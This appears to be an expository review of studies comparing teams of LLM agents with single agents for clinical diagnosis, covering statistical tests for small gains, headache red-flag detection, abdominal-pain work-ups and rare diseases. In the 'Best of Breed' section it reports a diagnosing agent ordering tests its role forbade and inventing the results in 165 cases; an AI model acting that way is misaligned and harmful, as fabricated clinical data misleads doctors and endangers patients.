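Wang also gives a rule of thumb for the standard error, the typical size of the total error due to chance, when each model answers each question once. For the difference in accuracy between two models, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. With an accuracy of 0.71 and 1,260 answers, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The team's gain in the first run was 0.5 points, or six more right answers. By the usual convention, a gain has to be about twice the standard error to count as statistically significant, which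 here means 2.5 points, or 32 more right answers.

The rule may be somewhat off in this case. Wang found that it held on tests such as coding and mathematics problems, in comparisons mostly between different models. A team and a single agent built on the same Llama model may agree more often than different models do, which would make the noise smaller. But the 1,260 answers come from only 420 notes, and three answers about the same patient are not independent, which could make the noise larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. With only three questions per note, the effect is probably much smaller.

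### Counting the disagreements

A more precise test looks only at the cases where one method was right and the other wrong. Notes that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to tell them apart. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to do this. If only the team was right on b notes and only the single agent was right on c notes, the test calculates

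χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the methods were equally good, b and c should be about equal. A χ² above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning equally good methods would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time.

On heart failure in the first run, b − c is 7. The result then depends on how many disagreements there were in total:

| Notes on which the methods disagreed | Only the team right | Only the single agent right | χ² | p-value |
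|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 5.44 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 4.45 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 10 | 3 | 3.77 | 0.05 |
| 21 | 14 | 7 | 2.33 | 0.13 |
| 41 | 24 | 17 | 1.20 | 0.27 |

The gain is significant only if the methods disagreed on fewer than 13 of the 420 notes, since 13 disagreements give a p-value of 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold. An exact version of the test is more reliable with numbers this small, and it lowers the maximum to nine disagreements. The results for kidney injury and sepsis provide no evidence that the team is better, since the net differences there were 0 and −1.

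Lee and colleagues show the disagreements in a bar chart and comment that the bars for the two kinds "can appear similar in height". Bars of nine and two would not look similar, although the comment isn't specific to heart failure. The printed transcripts include one heart failure note that only the single agent got right, so there must have been at least nine disagreements.

The single agent's two runs give a better idea of the likely number of disagreements. They differed by 18 right answers, despite using the same method. If they had disagreed on fewer than about 85 of the 1,260 answers, that difference would have been significant by McNemar's test. A significant difference is unlikely between two runs of the same method, so they probably disagreed on at least 7% of the answers. A team's vote varies less than a single answer, which should reduce its disagreements with the single agent,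 but its different prompts should add some. If the two methods disagreed on 5% to 10% of the heart failure notes, that would be 21 to 42 notes, and chance could easily produce the gain of seven.

### An interval for the difference in F1

McNemar's test compares accuracy, and there is no equally simple formula for comparing F1 scores. Researchers usually use the paired bootstrap instead, which imitates drawing a new sample of patients by resampling the notes in the study. A program draws 420 notes at random from the study's 420, putting each one back before the next draw, so some notes appear twice or more and others not at all. It calculates both methods' macro-averaged F1 scores from their original answers for those notes and records the difference. The program does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the data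 are compatible with no gain.

Both methods have to be scored on the same draw. A draw with many difficult notes lowers both scores, and most of this effect cancels out in the difference. The program should also draw whole notes, each with its answers to all three questions, because of the grouping Miller describes.

This requires a list of every answer, which the published totals do not provide, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If the two methods disagreed on 10% of the notes for each condition, and equally often for sick and healthy patients, the standard error of the difference in macro-averaged F1 would be about 0.014. The interval for the first run would then be roughly −0.02 to +0.04. With 5% disagreement, it would be about −0.01 to +0.03. In either case, the team could be slightly worse than the single agent or better by several times the reported gain.

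Researchers can also bootstrap the results of several runs to see whether a gain holds up when the randomness changes. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) did this for small changes to ordinary machine-learning models. Single runs often showed attractive gains of 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points. On a dataset of news articles, a standard unpaired test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 after three runs, which many researchers would report as significant. The paper's paired procedure was consistently more conservative on the same gains.

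### How many patients it would take

Miller gives a formula for planning a test that is large enough. When each method answers each question once, it comes to approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of cases on which the methods disagree and δ is the gain in accuracy that the researchers want to detect. The constant assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a gain that really exists. To detect a gain of one percentage point with 10% disagreement, a study needs about 7,800 cases. With 5% disagreement it needs about 3,900, and with 20% about 15,700. Confirming a gain as small as the one in the first run, half a point, would take nearly 35,000.

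With 1,260 answers and 10% disagreement, the smallest gain a study could reliably detect is 2.5 points. For a single condition with 420 notes, it is 4.3 points. Detecting a gain in F1 would probably take even more notes, because F1 depends heavily on the patients who have the condition, and only 92 had heart failure.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Card and colleagues examined the improvements that papers had claimed on widely used language tests. On a test with 1,725 items, a new model would have needed to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the comparison to be reliable, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. The researchers also warn that a statistically significant result from a study this small will tend to exaggerate the gain, because only a chance overestimate is large enough to reach significance.

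Running the models again is easier than adding notes, because someone has to label each new note, while another run takes only computing time. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. But averaging removes only prediction noise, so past a certain point the smallest detectable gain can be reduced further only by adding new patients.

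### Are three more sepsis patients worth four false alarms?

To test Lee and colleagues' claim that the team's trade on sepsis was worthwhile, one can use a measure called net benefit. It starts from the threshold probability, which *Decision curve analysis* defines as the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. If a doctor would act at a 10% probability, she accepts nine needless interventions for every necessary one, so a false alarm must cost her one ninth of what a true case is worth. For a threshold p and n patients,

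net benefit = (TP − FP × p / (1 − p)) / n

The team finds three more patients with sepsis and raises four more false alarms. This improves the net benefit if 3 is greater than 4 × p / (1 − p), which holds when p is below 3/7, or about 43%. That is the same as saying that missing a patient with sepsis is more than one and a third times as bad as a false alarm.

Few doctors would disagree with that. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on ovarian tumours. When clinicians from different countries discussed what probability of cancer should justify advanced surgery, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. Ordering a blood culture for suspected sepsis is a much smaller step than advanced surgery. Lee and colleagues are right on this point, provided that the three-patient effect is real.

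Decision curve analysis compares a system with the two simplest policies, acting on every patient and acting on none. Below a threshold of about 13%, acting on all 420 patients has a higher net benefit than following either the team or the single agent. A doctor who would order a test at a 5% probability of sepsis would therefore do better to test everyone, at least in a group of patients in which 31% have sepsis. This limits the team's advantage to thresholds between about 13% and 43%.

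Results for the other conditions were less consistent, and which method flagged more patients varied with the condition and the run. On heart failure in the first run, the team raised fewer false alarms and missed no more patients, so it was better at any threshold. In the second run, it missed three more patients but avoided 15 false alarms, which is better only at thresholds above about 17%. On kidney injury in the second run, it found four more patients but raised nine more false alarms, which is better only at thresholds below about 31%.

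### Could a different prompt do the same?

Any system that answers "yes" or "no" has an implicit threshold for answering "yes". Lowering it catches more true cases and produces more false alarms, even if the system is no better at telling who has the condition. In the first run, the team answered "yes" more often than the single agent on sepsis (181 times against 174) and kidney injury (172 against 166), as one would expect if the team format had only lowered the threshold.

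The team's trade was clearly better than adding "yes" answers at random. Of the 246 patients for whom the single agent answered "no" on sepsis, 33 had it, so picking from that group at random would produce about 19 false alarms for every three cases found. But a researcher could also improve on random picking with a single model, by telling it to answer "yes" whenever it estimates at least a one-in-three chance of sepsis. That threshold is based on a proof by Lipton and colleagues that a system with accurate probabilities gets its highest F1 by answering "yes" whenever the probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. For sepsis, half the best F1 is probably a little above 0.3, and for heart failure it should be lower still. A model that answers "yes" only when the diagnosis is more likely than not could therefore improve its F1 by lowering its threshold, without any change in its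 medical judgment.

Another option is to sample five answers from the single model and count a case as positive if at least two say "yes". Varying the required number of votes from one to five would give a curve of the single model's recall against its false alarms. If the team found more patients than the single model at the same number of false alarms, it would be better at diagnosis. Otherwise, it would only be using a different threshold for saying "yes". Lee and colleagues tested the single agent with one prompt and one answer per question, so their results give only one point on that curve.

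Even that point varied a good deal by chance. With the same prompt, the single agent found five more patients with sepsis in its first run than in its second and raised seven fewer false alarms. That difference is better than the trade-off from using the team.

### Why a small gain may still matter

The results lean towards the team. Over the two runs, it gave 22 more right answers out of 2,520. If the methods disagree on 10% of the answers, chance would typically produce a difference of about 16 either way. Chance could therefore easily produce a lead of 22, but such a lead is still more likely if the team is slightly better than if it is not. The team also had the higher macro-averaged F1 in both runs, which would happen about one time in four if the two methods were equally good.

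A gain this small could matter in practice if it were real. The team found six more of the 355 true cases in the first run, or about 17 per 1,000. In a hospital system that treats 100,000 patients with these conditions every year, that rate would mean finding about 1,700 more of them. If the team could run automatically overnight, the extra computing might be a minor concern. Medicine has adopted treatments with smaller benefits, usually after trials with thousands of patients.

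But the same multiplication applies to a small loss, which the data do not rule out. The second run adds less support than it seems to, because it used the same notes and because Lee and colleagues chose the dynamic team partly for its lead in both runs.

### A checklist for small gains

- Convert the scores into numbers of patients. A gain of 0.01 may be six answers.
- Calculate what a program that always answers "yes" would score, and one that always answers "no".
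- Find out how much the baseline's score changes when the researchers run it again. If they ran it only once, assume that a gain of one or two points could be noise.
- Look for the number of cases on which the methods disagreed. If one method is ahead by k right answers, the lead is significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about k²/3.84 cases.
- Compare the number of cases with 7.85 × d / δ². If the study is much too small, a gain that looks significant is probably exaggerated.
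- Work out how many extra false alarms came with each extra patient found, and at what probability of disease a doctor would accept that.
- Check whether a single model could have made the same trade with a different prompt, a lower bar for "yes", or as many samples as the team had.
- Check whether the researchers chose the winning version on the same patients they used to report its score.

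## Splitting a diagnosis into parts: headache and abdominal pain

In the hospital-note study, all five specialists answered the same question about the same text. A team can also divide a case so that each agent does a different part of the work, without debating. Two groups of researchers tested this on patients with headaches and abdominal pain. A third tested it on routine tasks such as looking up articles and calculating doses.

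Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a team usually differs from its baseline in several ways. *AI Consilium* lists more generated text, longer inputs, a supervising agent, different prompts and sometimes added medical knowledge. Any of these could improve the team's results even if the agents' interaction contributed nothing. The headache study is useful because it varied two of the factors separately.

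### Seven warning signs

Most headaches are harmless. A secondary headache is a symptom of something else, such as a bleed, an infection or a tumour, and may need urgent treatment. Family doctors look for "red flags" that suggest one. In June 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, described a team of agents that does the same. They extracted 141 features from ten North American guidelines and settled on seven red flags that the guidelines consistently list:

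- thunderclap headache, a severe pain that comes on suddenly
- meningismus, a stiff neck or another sign that the membranes around the brain are irritated
- papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by high pressure inside the skull
- temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries at the temples
- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness in one arm
- a systemic illness, one that affects the whole body
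- the first or worst headache of the patient's life, at age 40 or older

Each red flag has its own agent. An orchestrator agent assigns work to the others. It reads the patient description and lists the agents that should review it, with a short reason and quotations from the text. Those agents work in parallel, and each answers yes or no with an explanation. Small models sometimes fail to call an agent they have listed, so an ordinary program runs any that were missed and then collects the answers. The agents never read each other's reasoning, and there is no vote.

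The test set has 90 cases. Seventy come from PMC-Patients, a collection of 167,000 patient summaries taken from published case reports, and 20 come from news and journal articles. Thunderclap headache is the most common red flag, with 22 cases, and focal deficits are the least common, with four.

All 90 patients had secondary headaches, so the study tests whether a system can name the right red flags in such patients, but not whether it can distinguish them from the far larger number of people with migraine. Family doctors need that second ability most. Wu and colleagues changed "diagnosis" to "red flag detection" in several places between the preprint and the journal version, which is more accurate.

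The preprint, which Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues (2025) posted in December under the same title, describes one clinical expert who labelled the cases. The journal version adds a second headache specialist, who reviewed every label and settled disagreements with the first. Yet the scores in the two versions are identical to the third decimal place. Either the second review changed no labels that affected the scores, or it had already happened before the preprint, or nobody recalculated the results.

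### One model or a team, a question or a guideline

The experiment has a two-by-two design. Either a single model judges all seven red flags in one step, or the team judges them. The prompt is either a plain question or a passage based on clinical guidelines. For papilledema, the plain question is whether the patient has it, yes or no, and why. The guideline prompt defines the red flag, lists words and findings to look for, and gives a rule for answering yes.

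Wu and colleagues ran all four combinations on five open models, with the randomness turned off. They calculated an F1 score for each patient by comparing the system's list of red flags with the experts' list, then averaged the scores over the 90 patients.

| Model | Single model, question | Single model, guidelines | Team, question | Team, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
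| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |
| Average | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.578 |

The team with guidelines scored highest on four of the five models. On Llama-3.1-8b, the oldest of them, the single model with a plain question scored slightly higher, at 0.530 against 0.519. The journal's table marks 0.530 in bold as that model's best result, but the team with guidelines is still described in the text as having "consistently produced the highest F1 scores across all evaluated models". In both versions, Qwen-14b's single-model score is 0.558 in the text and 0.568 in the table. If the table is right, the team's gain on that model is 0.035 instead of 0.045.

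The abstract also reports that the gains were larger in smaller models. The table doesn't support this when the baseline is a single model asked a plain question. From that baseline, the largest model gained 0.063, while Qwen-8b gained 0.037 and Llama-3.1-8b lost 0.011. The claim holds only for the gain from adding guidelines to a team, which was 0.218 for Qwen-8b and 0.042 for Qwen-30b.

With 90 patients, getting one case entirely right instead of entirely wrong changes the average score by 0.011. Qwen-30b's gain of 0.063 is therefore equivalent to about six more correct cases, and Llama's loss to one fewer. Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and chance could explain several of these differences. Qwen-8b's fall from 0.557 to 0.376 with the team alone is equivalent to about 16 fewer correct cases, which is harder to attribute to chance.

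The absolute scores are low too. The experts assigned about one red flag per patient, so a program that always answered "yes" to all seven would score about 0.25. The best system scored well above that, at 0.605, but its precision was 0.600. Wu and colleagues write that this is not good enough for use with patients, and that recall matters more than precision in screening because a doctor can check a false alarm. But Qwen-30b had slightly higher recall alone with a plain question (0.806) than in the team with guidelines (0.796), so the team's advantage on that model came from raising fewer false alarms.

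### How much of the gain needs both

If the team and the guidelines each helped independently, the change in F1 from using both would equal the sum of their separate changes. The next table gives each change relative to a single model asked a plain question. The last column is the combined change minus the sum of the two separate changes.

| Model | Guidelines only | Team only | Both | Both, minus the two separate effects |
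|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | −0.047 | +0.021 | +0.063 | +0.089 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | −0.015 | −0.005 | +0.094 | +0.114 |
| Qwen-14b | −0.012 | −0.038 | +0.035 | +0.085 |
| Qwen-8b | −0.037 | −0.181 | +0.037 | +0.255 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | −0.022 | −0.122 | −0.011 | +0.133 |
| Average | −0.027 | −0.065 | +0.044 | +0.135 |

On average, giving the single model guidelines lowered its score, and replacing it with a team without guidelines lowered it more. If the two effects simply added together, the team with guidelines would have an F1 of 0.443, but it scored 0.578. The average gain therefore depends entirely on combining the two. Qwen-30b is the only exception, since the team alone produced about a third of its gain. The interaction, shown in the last column, is positive for all five models. This makes it the most consistent result in the study, although all five models read the same 90 cases.

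The result depends heavily on the baseline. The team scored 0.070 higher than the single model when both used guideline prompts, but 0.065 lower when both were asked plain questions. The fairest comparison is between the best version of each, which gives a difference of 0.044.

### Why guidelines might work only in pieces

Wu and colleagues suggest that a single model has difficulty making full use of a long guideline prompt. It has to process seven definitions, seven lists of signs and seven rules at once, whereas each agent in the team gets only the part it needs.

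Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, where they used Gemini models to turn 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. They found that every rule they added to a prompt, however precise, made the models, especially reasoning models, more likely to overthink simple cases and apply unnecessary exceptions.

It is less clear why the team did so badly with plain questions. Qwen-8b's team found 72% of the red flags with guidelines and only 53% without. The difference must lie mostly in the specialists' answers, because the orchestrator, which may send cases to the wrong agents when the model is small, seems to have worked the same way under both kinds of prompt. A model that judges all seven red flags together can compare them and pick the one that fits best, but an agent asked only about papilledema can't, so it may depend more on a definition.

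One case, a patient with a fungal infection of the brain's membranes, shows how an agent can use rules from the guideline prompt. The experts had labelled the case with both systemic illness and meningismus. The Llama team reported only the systemic illness, while the Qwen-30b team reported both. The Qwen-30b team's systemic-illness agent reasoned that, "according to the criteria", long-term treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system counts as systemic illness, a rule given in its prompt.

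Part of the benefit may have come from word matching. Wu and colleagues found their PMC-Patients cases by searching titles for red-flag terms, and the guideline prompt for thunderclap headache lists "thunderclap", "thunderclap headache" and the abbreviation "TCH" as terms to look for. Such lists might help less on ordinary clinic notes, where doctors may not use the textbook term. The same prompt also lists "worst headache ever experienced", which overlaps with a red flag that has its own agent and could lead both agents to answer yes.

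The study also doesn't compare the team with a single model given the same seven guideline prompts one after another, which would show whether the team itself matters. A short program could do this without an orchestrator. Since the agents never communicate, this would be almost the same procedure, and it might work equally well. *CPGPrompt* (2026) describes another way to break up a guideline, without specialist roles. It converts the text into a decision tree, and a model answers one question at each branch until it reaches a recommendation.

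The baseline also may not have been a chain-of-thought baseline. The printed prompts call for a yes or no followed by an explanation. For a model that does not reason unless prompted to, such as Llama-3.1-8b, the explanation comes too late to improve the answer.

### Three stages of a work-up

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues divided diagnosis by stage instead of by disease in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (June 2025). They used MIMIC-CDM, a set of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied the notes for Lee and colleagues. The patients had one of four conditions: appendicitis (957 cases), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder; 648), pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas; 538) or diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the colon wall; 257).

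The task is a step-by-step work-up that starts from the patient's history. In the first stage, the system requests physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans. A separate model looks up the results in the real record and returns only those requested. In the second stage, the system labels each laboratory value as high, normal or low. In the third, it gives a ranked list of up to five diagnoses.

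A single agent does all three stages and can move back and forth between them. It is prompted to write out its thoughts before each request and before the final diagnosis, so it is a chain-of-thought baseline. In a team, one agent gathers information until it declares it has finished, a second interprets the laboratory values, and a third makes the diagnosis but cannot order more tests.

Bedi and colleagues used eight models from 2024 and early 2025. They set aside 20 cases for writing prompts, used 1,190 to choose components, and tested eight single agents and 26 teams on the remaining 1,190.

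The team was more accurate in 52.9% of all pairings of a team with a single agent, which is close to half. The median team was right in 73.0% of cases and the median single agent in 74.0%. The best team reached 77.39% and the best single agent 75.63%, but the best of 26 teams would tend to score higher than the best of eight single agents even if teams had no advantage.

### The best parts made a poor team

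Bedi and colleagues built one team, which they call the "Best of Breed" system, by picking the best model for each stage. GPT-4o gathered information, GPT-4.1 interpreted the laboratory values, and Gemini-2.0-Flash made the diagnosis. The team was right in 67.65% of cases, nearly ten percentage points below the best team and eight below Gemini-2.0-Flash working alone. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The researchers use the term "optimization paradox" for this result, in which a system built from the best components performs poorly as a whole.

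In 7.06% of the Best of Breed team's transcripts, GPT-4o stopped gathering information before it had everything essential, often missing a scan in patients with pancreatitis. In 165 of the 1,190 cases (13.87%), Gemini-2.0-Flash tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and invented the results. The diagnosing agent in the best team invented results in five cases (0.42%). The Best of Breed team failed to correctly diagnose 174 patients whom the best team diagnosed correctly. Invented results accounted for 81 of these failures and missing information for another 63.

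Bedi and colleagues think that models from different companies have different "communication styles", so information gets lost or misread when one hands over to another. Teams with three different models did score lower than other teams. But each agent received the complete conversation history, which leaves little room for information to be lost in a handover. The results for individual teams suggest a simpler explanation, that the method for choosing the parts was poor.

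The researchers chose the gathering agent by dividing each model's coverage, the share of guideline-recommended examinations and tests it requested, by the number of tests it ordered. This ratio favors models that order few tests, and it did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy across the 34 systems. To rule out models that ordered too little, the researchers also required coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o had reached 0.64 when it worked alone on the first half of the cases, but its coverage as the gatherer in the Best of Breed team was only 0.46, which would have disqualified it. It requested an average of 1.7 laboratory tests per patient, compared with 4.3 in the best team.

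The teams line up clearly by which model gathered the information:

| Model gathering information | Number of teams | Coverage | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3 | 0.71 | 75.9–77.4% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 4 | 0.79–0.80 | 73.2–76.2% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 3 | 0.62–0.63 | 74.7–75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 4 | 0.81–0.83 | 72.4–75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.59–0.60 | 69.2–71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0.45–0.46 | 67.4–71.9% |

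The table leaves out o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which each gathered information for only one team. Every team that used GPT-4o to gather information scored lower than every team that used Gemini-2.0-Flash to do so. Replacing only GPT-4o with Claude-3.5-Sonnet in the Best of Breed team raised its accuracy from 67.65% to 73.19%, even though the new team still used models from three companies. GPT-4o gathered information for four of the six teams with three different models, so their low scores may have little to do with mixing models.

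The choice of diagnosing agent was also a mistake. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the highest accuracy when each model did the whole work-up alone, but that score reflects both how well a model gathers information and how well it uses it. When GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 handled the first two stages, Llama-3.3-70b diagnosed 71.85% of patients correctly, Claude-3.5-Sonnet 70.59% and Gemini-2.0-Flash 67.65%. When Gemini-2.0-Flash handled the first two stages, GPT-4o diagnosed 77.39% correctly and Gemini 75.88%. The best team therefore had Gemini gathering information and GPT-4o diagnosing, nearly the reverse of the Best of Breed team.

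Part of the paradox remains after these corrections. When Gemini-2.0-Flash worked alone, it rarely had to diagnose with too little information, because it could order another test. Giving it only the last stage removed that option and exposed a weakness that had not shown in its earlier score. A test of each part alone could not have revealed this, so Bedi and colleagues are right that hospitals should test the complete system before using it.

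### One model against three copies of itself

The appendix also includes data for a cleaner test of whether dividing the work helps. For each of the eight models, it gives the accuracy of the model alone and of a team in which that model does all three stages.

| Model | Alone | Team of three | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63.45% | 76.97% | +13.52 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 71.09% | 74.96% | +3.87 |
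| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 70.59% | 74.29% | +3.70 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 75.63% | 75.88% | +0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 73.95% | 72.44% | −1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.37% | 71.76% | −2.61 |
| GPT-4o | 73.95% | 71.01% | −2.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.95% | 53.95% | −20.00 |

Four models gained and four lost. The two extreme results came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning models in the study. Without them, the average difference is about a tenth of a point.

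The team helped o3-mini a lot because, working alone, the model ordered almost no tests (an average of 0.03 per patient) and guessed from the history. In the team, one agent's only job was to gather information, so it ordered tests. A sentence in the single agent's prompt requiring an examination and blood tests before any diagnosis might have had much the same effect.

Schwethelm and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in newer models. Qwen3.6 requested less information on average when they turned reasoning on, and so did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite when they turned it up. Qwen's accuracy fell by one point, while Gemini's rose by about two.

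DeepSeek-R1's collapse is harder to explain. Its team covered 76% of the recommended examinations and tests, more than most teams, so it was not short of information. But in more than a third of cases, its list of five diagnoses left out the correct one. Bedi and colleagues exclude this team from one analysis as an outlier and do not explain the collapse. Answers in the wrong format are a possible cause.

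Dividing the work saved money for seven of the eight models. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the team cost around 40% less to run than the single agent. The exception was o3-mini, whose single agent was already cheap to run because it did so little work.

### Newer models on the same patients

Later models have changed the results more than any of these team designs did. Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Clinician*, ran several methods on the same 2,400 patients in April 2026, using GPT-4.1-mini. With chain-of-thought prompting, the single model named the right main diagnosis in 89.81% of cases. Four teams designed by other researchers scored between 69.08% and 89.05%, and Lv and colleagues' own system scored 90.67%. The same four teams also scored below the single model with GPT-5-nano. These figures are not comparable with those of Bedi and colleagues, because Lv and colleagues counted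 an answer as correct if a program scored it as similar enough to the right one.

In November 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues published a larger successor to MIMIC-CDM, with 10,000 patients and 19 conditions. Single agents using 2026 models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 gathered their own information and diagnosed 82% to 88% of patients correctly. Their prompt listed the possible diagnoses, an advantage the 2025 agents did not have. The researchers did not test teams, so it is unknown whether dividing the stages would still help models at this level.

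The smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, was right in 82.0% of the original four-condition cases, where it received all the information at the start, but in only 51.3% of the new cases, where it had to ask for information. Some of that drop is due to the longer list of conditions. But the larger models lost only one to seven points, so a weak model seems to have particular trouble deciding what to ask for.

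### Eighty tasks at once

The largest advantage for a divided team comes from a study that did not involve diagnosis. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (March 2026) tested what happens when many unrelated requests arrive together. The tasks were finding research abstracts in a database, extracting fields from a discharge note, and calculating a drug dose. The researchers state that these tasks do not represent medical reasoning.

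The experiment used four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B) and batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The single agent received the whole batch in one conversation and could use every tool. In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker, which had one tool and no access to the other tasks.

| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, all models | 73.1% | 16.6% |
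| Team, all models | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |
| Team, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the single agent and the team performed equally well on five tasks. The single agent failed only as its conversation filled up with other people's notes and doses. Its token use also grew sharply, because a model rereads the conversation at every step. At 80 tasks, it used 3.9 million tokens, about 49,000 per task. The team used 60,000, or 750 per task, almost the same rate as with five tasks. But the team was slower on small batches, taking about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks.

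Each worker does the same job whether the batch has five tasks or 80, so the team's own fall from 90.6% to 65.3% must have come mainly from the orchestrator, which still had to read the whole list and assemble all the answers. Weaker models did this badly. Some of the single agent's failures were also formatting failures, because Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B often returned no valid output for large batches and so scored nothing.

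*Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, presents the result as evidence that the future of medical AI is a coordinated team rather than one very capable system, though it cautions that gains are not automatic. But Klang and colleagues did not test a single model that starts a new conversation for each task. A hospital could use one model this way instead of giving it 80 unrelated tasks in a single conversation. Each task would then have the same short, separate context that a worker gets, and no orchestrator would have to keep track of all 80.

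## Rare diseases: one set of 302 cases and two generations of models

A doctor may see a particular rare disease once in a career or never, so hospitals often ask several specialists about such a patient. Rare diseases are therefore an obvious test for agents that discuss a whole case together, unlike the teams in the last section, which divided it up. In *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agent conversational large language models* (2025), Chen, Yi and colleagues built a set of 302 rare-disease cases to test such a team. Their agents used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), Almasoud gave the same cases to GPT-5.1 and found that teams helped much less.

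### Four doctors and a supervisor

Chen and colleagues took their cases from published clinical reports. The diseases come from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and fall into 33 categories. Each case has two versions. The "primary consultation" version contains what a doctor would know after a first visit, such as the history, the physical examination and the first test results. The follow-up version contains the complete information.

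Chen and colleagues' system, Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), has four doctor agents and a supervisor. The doctors speak in a fixed order. Each reads the conversation so far and offers a ranked list of diagnoses, which it can revise on its next turn. The supervisor comments on the lists, challenges weak points and writes the final answer when the doctors agree, or after 13 turns if they don't. Four doctors gave the best results of the several team sizes tested.

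*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each method put the right disease first at the primary consultation. In self-refine, one of the methods in the table, a single model criticises and revises its own answer.

| Method | Right first diagnosis | Cases out of 302 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 19.65% | 59 |
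| Chain of thought | 27.81% | 84 |
| Self-refine | 32.01% | 97 |
| Self-consistency | 32.45% | 98 |
| MAC | 34.11% | 103 |

MAC beat GPT-4's direct answers by 14.5 points, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Most of that gain did not require a team, since self-consistency, which needs only one model, beat the direct answers by 12.8 points. MAC got five more cases right than self-consistency, a lead that chance could easily produce. Choosing the number of doctors by their results on these same cases would also have raised MAC's score a little.

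With the complete information, MAC was right in 53.86% of cases and GPT-4 alone in 37.86%. Of the team's suggestions for further tests, 78.26% were helpful, compared with 58.17% of GPT-4's. The team used over 6,000 tokens per case, while a direct answer used 118. Since 118 tokens seems too few to include the case description, these figures probably count only what the models wrote.

MAC has since become a standard baseline for newer teams of agents. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MAC with seven later models on three other sets of cases. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, the paper's new system came first. A single agent given five worked examples with reasoning came second, with an average accuracy of about 51%. This chain-of-thought baseline therefore scored above MAC on that model,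 the reverse of the result with GPT-4.

### GPT-5.1 in four arrangements

Almasoud's March 2026 study compared a single agent with three teams on the primary consultation version of the 302 cases. Every agent used GPT-5.1.

The single agent reads the case as an "Expert Medical Diagnostician" and names the most likely disease. Its zero-shot prompt does not ask for any reasoning. Developers can adjust how much GPT-5.1 reasons before answering, but Almasoud does not state how much it reasoned here.

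In the hierarchy, a resident agent lists three possible diagnoses, a senior resident agent removes the least likely, and an attending physician agent picks one of the remaining two.

In the collaborative team, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist agent each analyse the case without seeing the others' work. A chairman agent then reads the case and the three opinions and decides, without a debate round.

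In the adversarial team, a proposer agent names a diagnosis. A critic agent must find evidence against it, even when the diagnosis is strong. The proposer then writes a rebuttal. A judge agent reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer.

GPT-5.1 scored the results using a separate prompt. An exact match or a recognised synonym earned 10 points, a near miss such as "muscular dystrophy" for Duchenne muscular dystrophy earned 5, and anything else earned 0. The diagnostic accuracy score is the average number of points as a percentage of the maximum.

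| Arrangement | Model calls | Score | Equivalent in cases out of 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 48.5% | 146.5 |
| Hierarchy | 3 | 50.0% | 151 |
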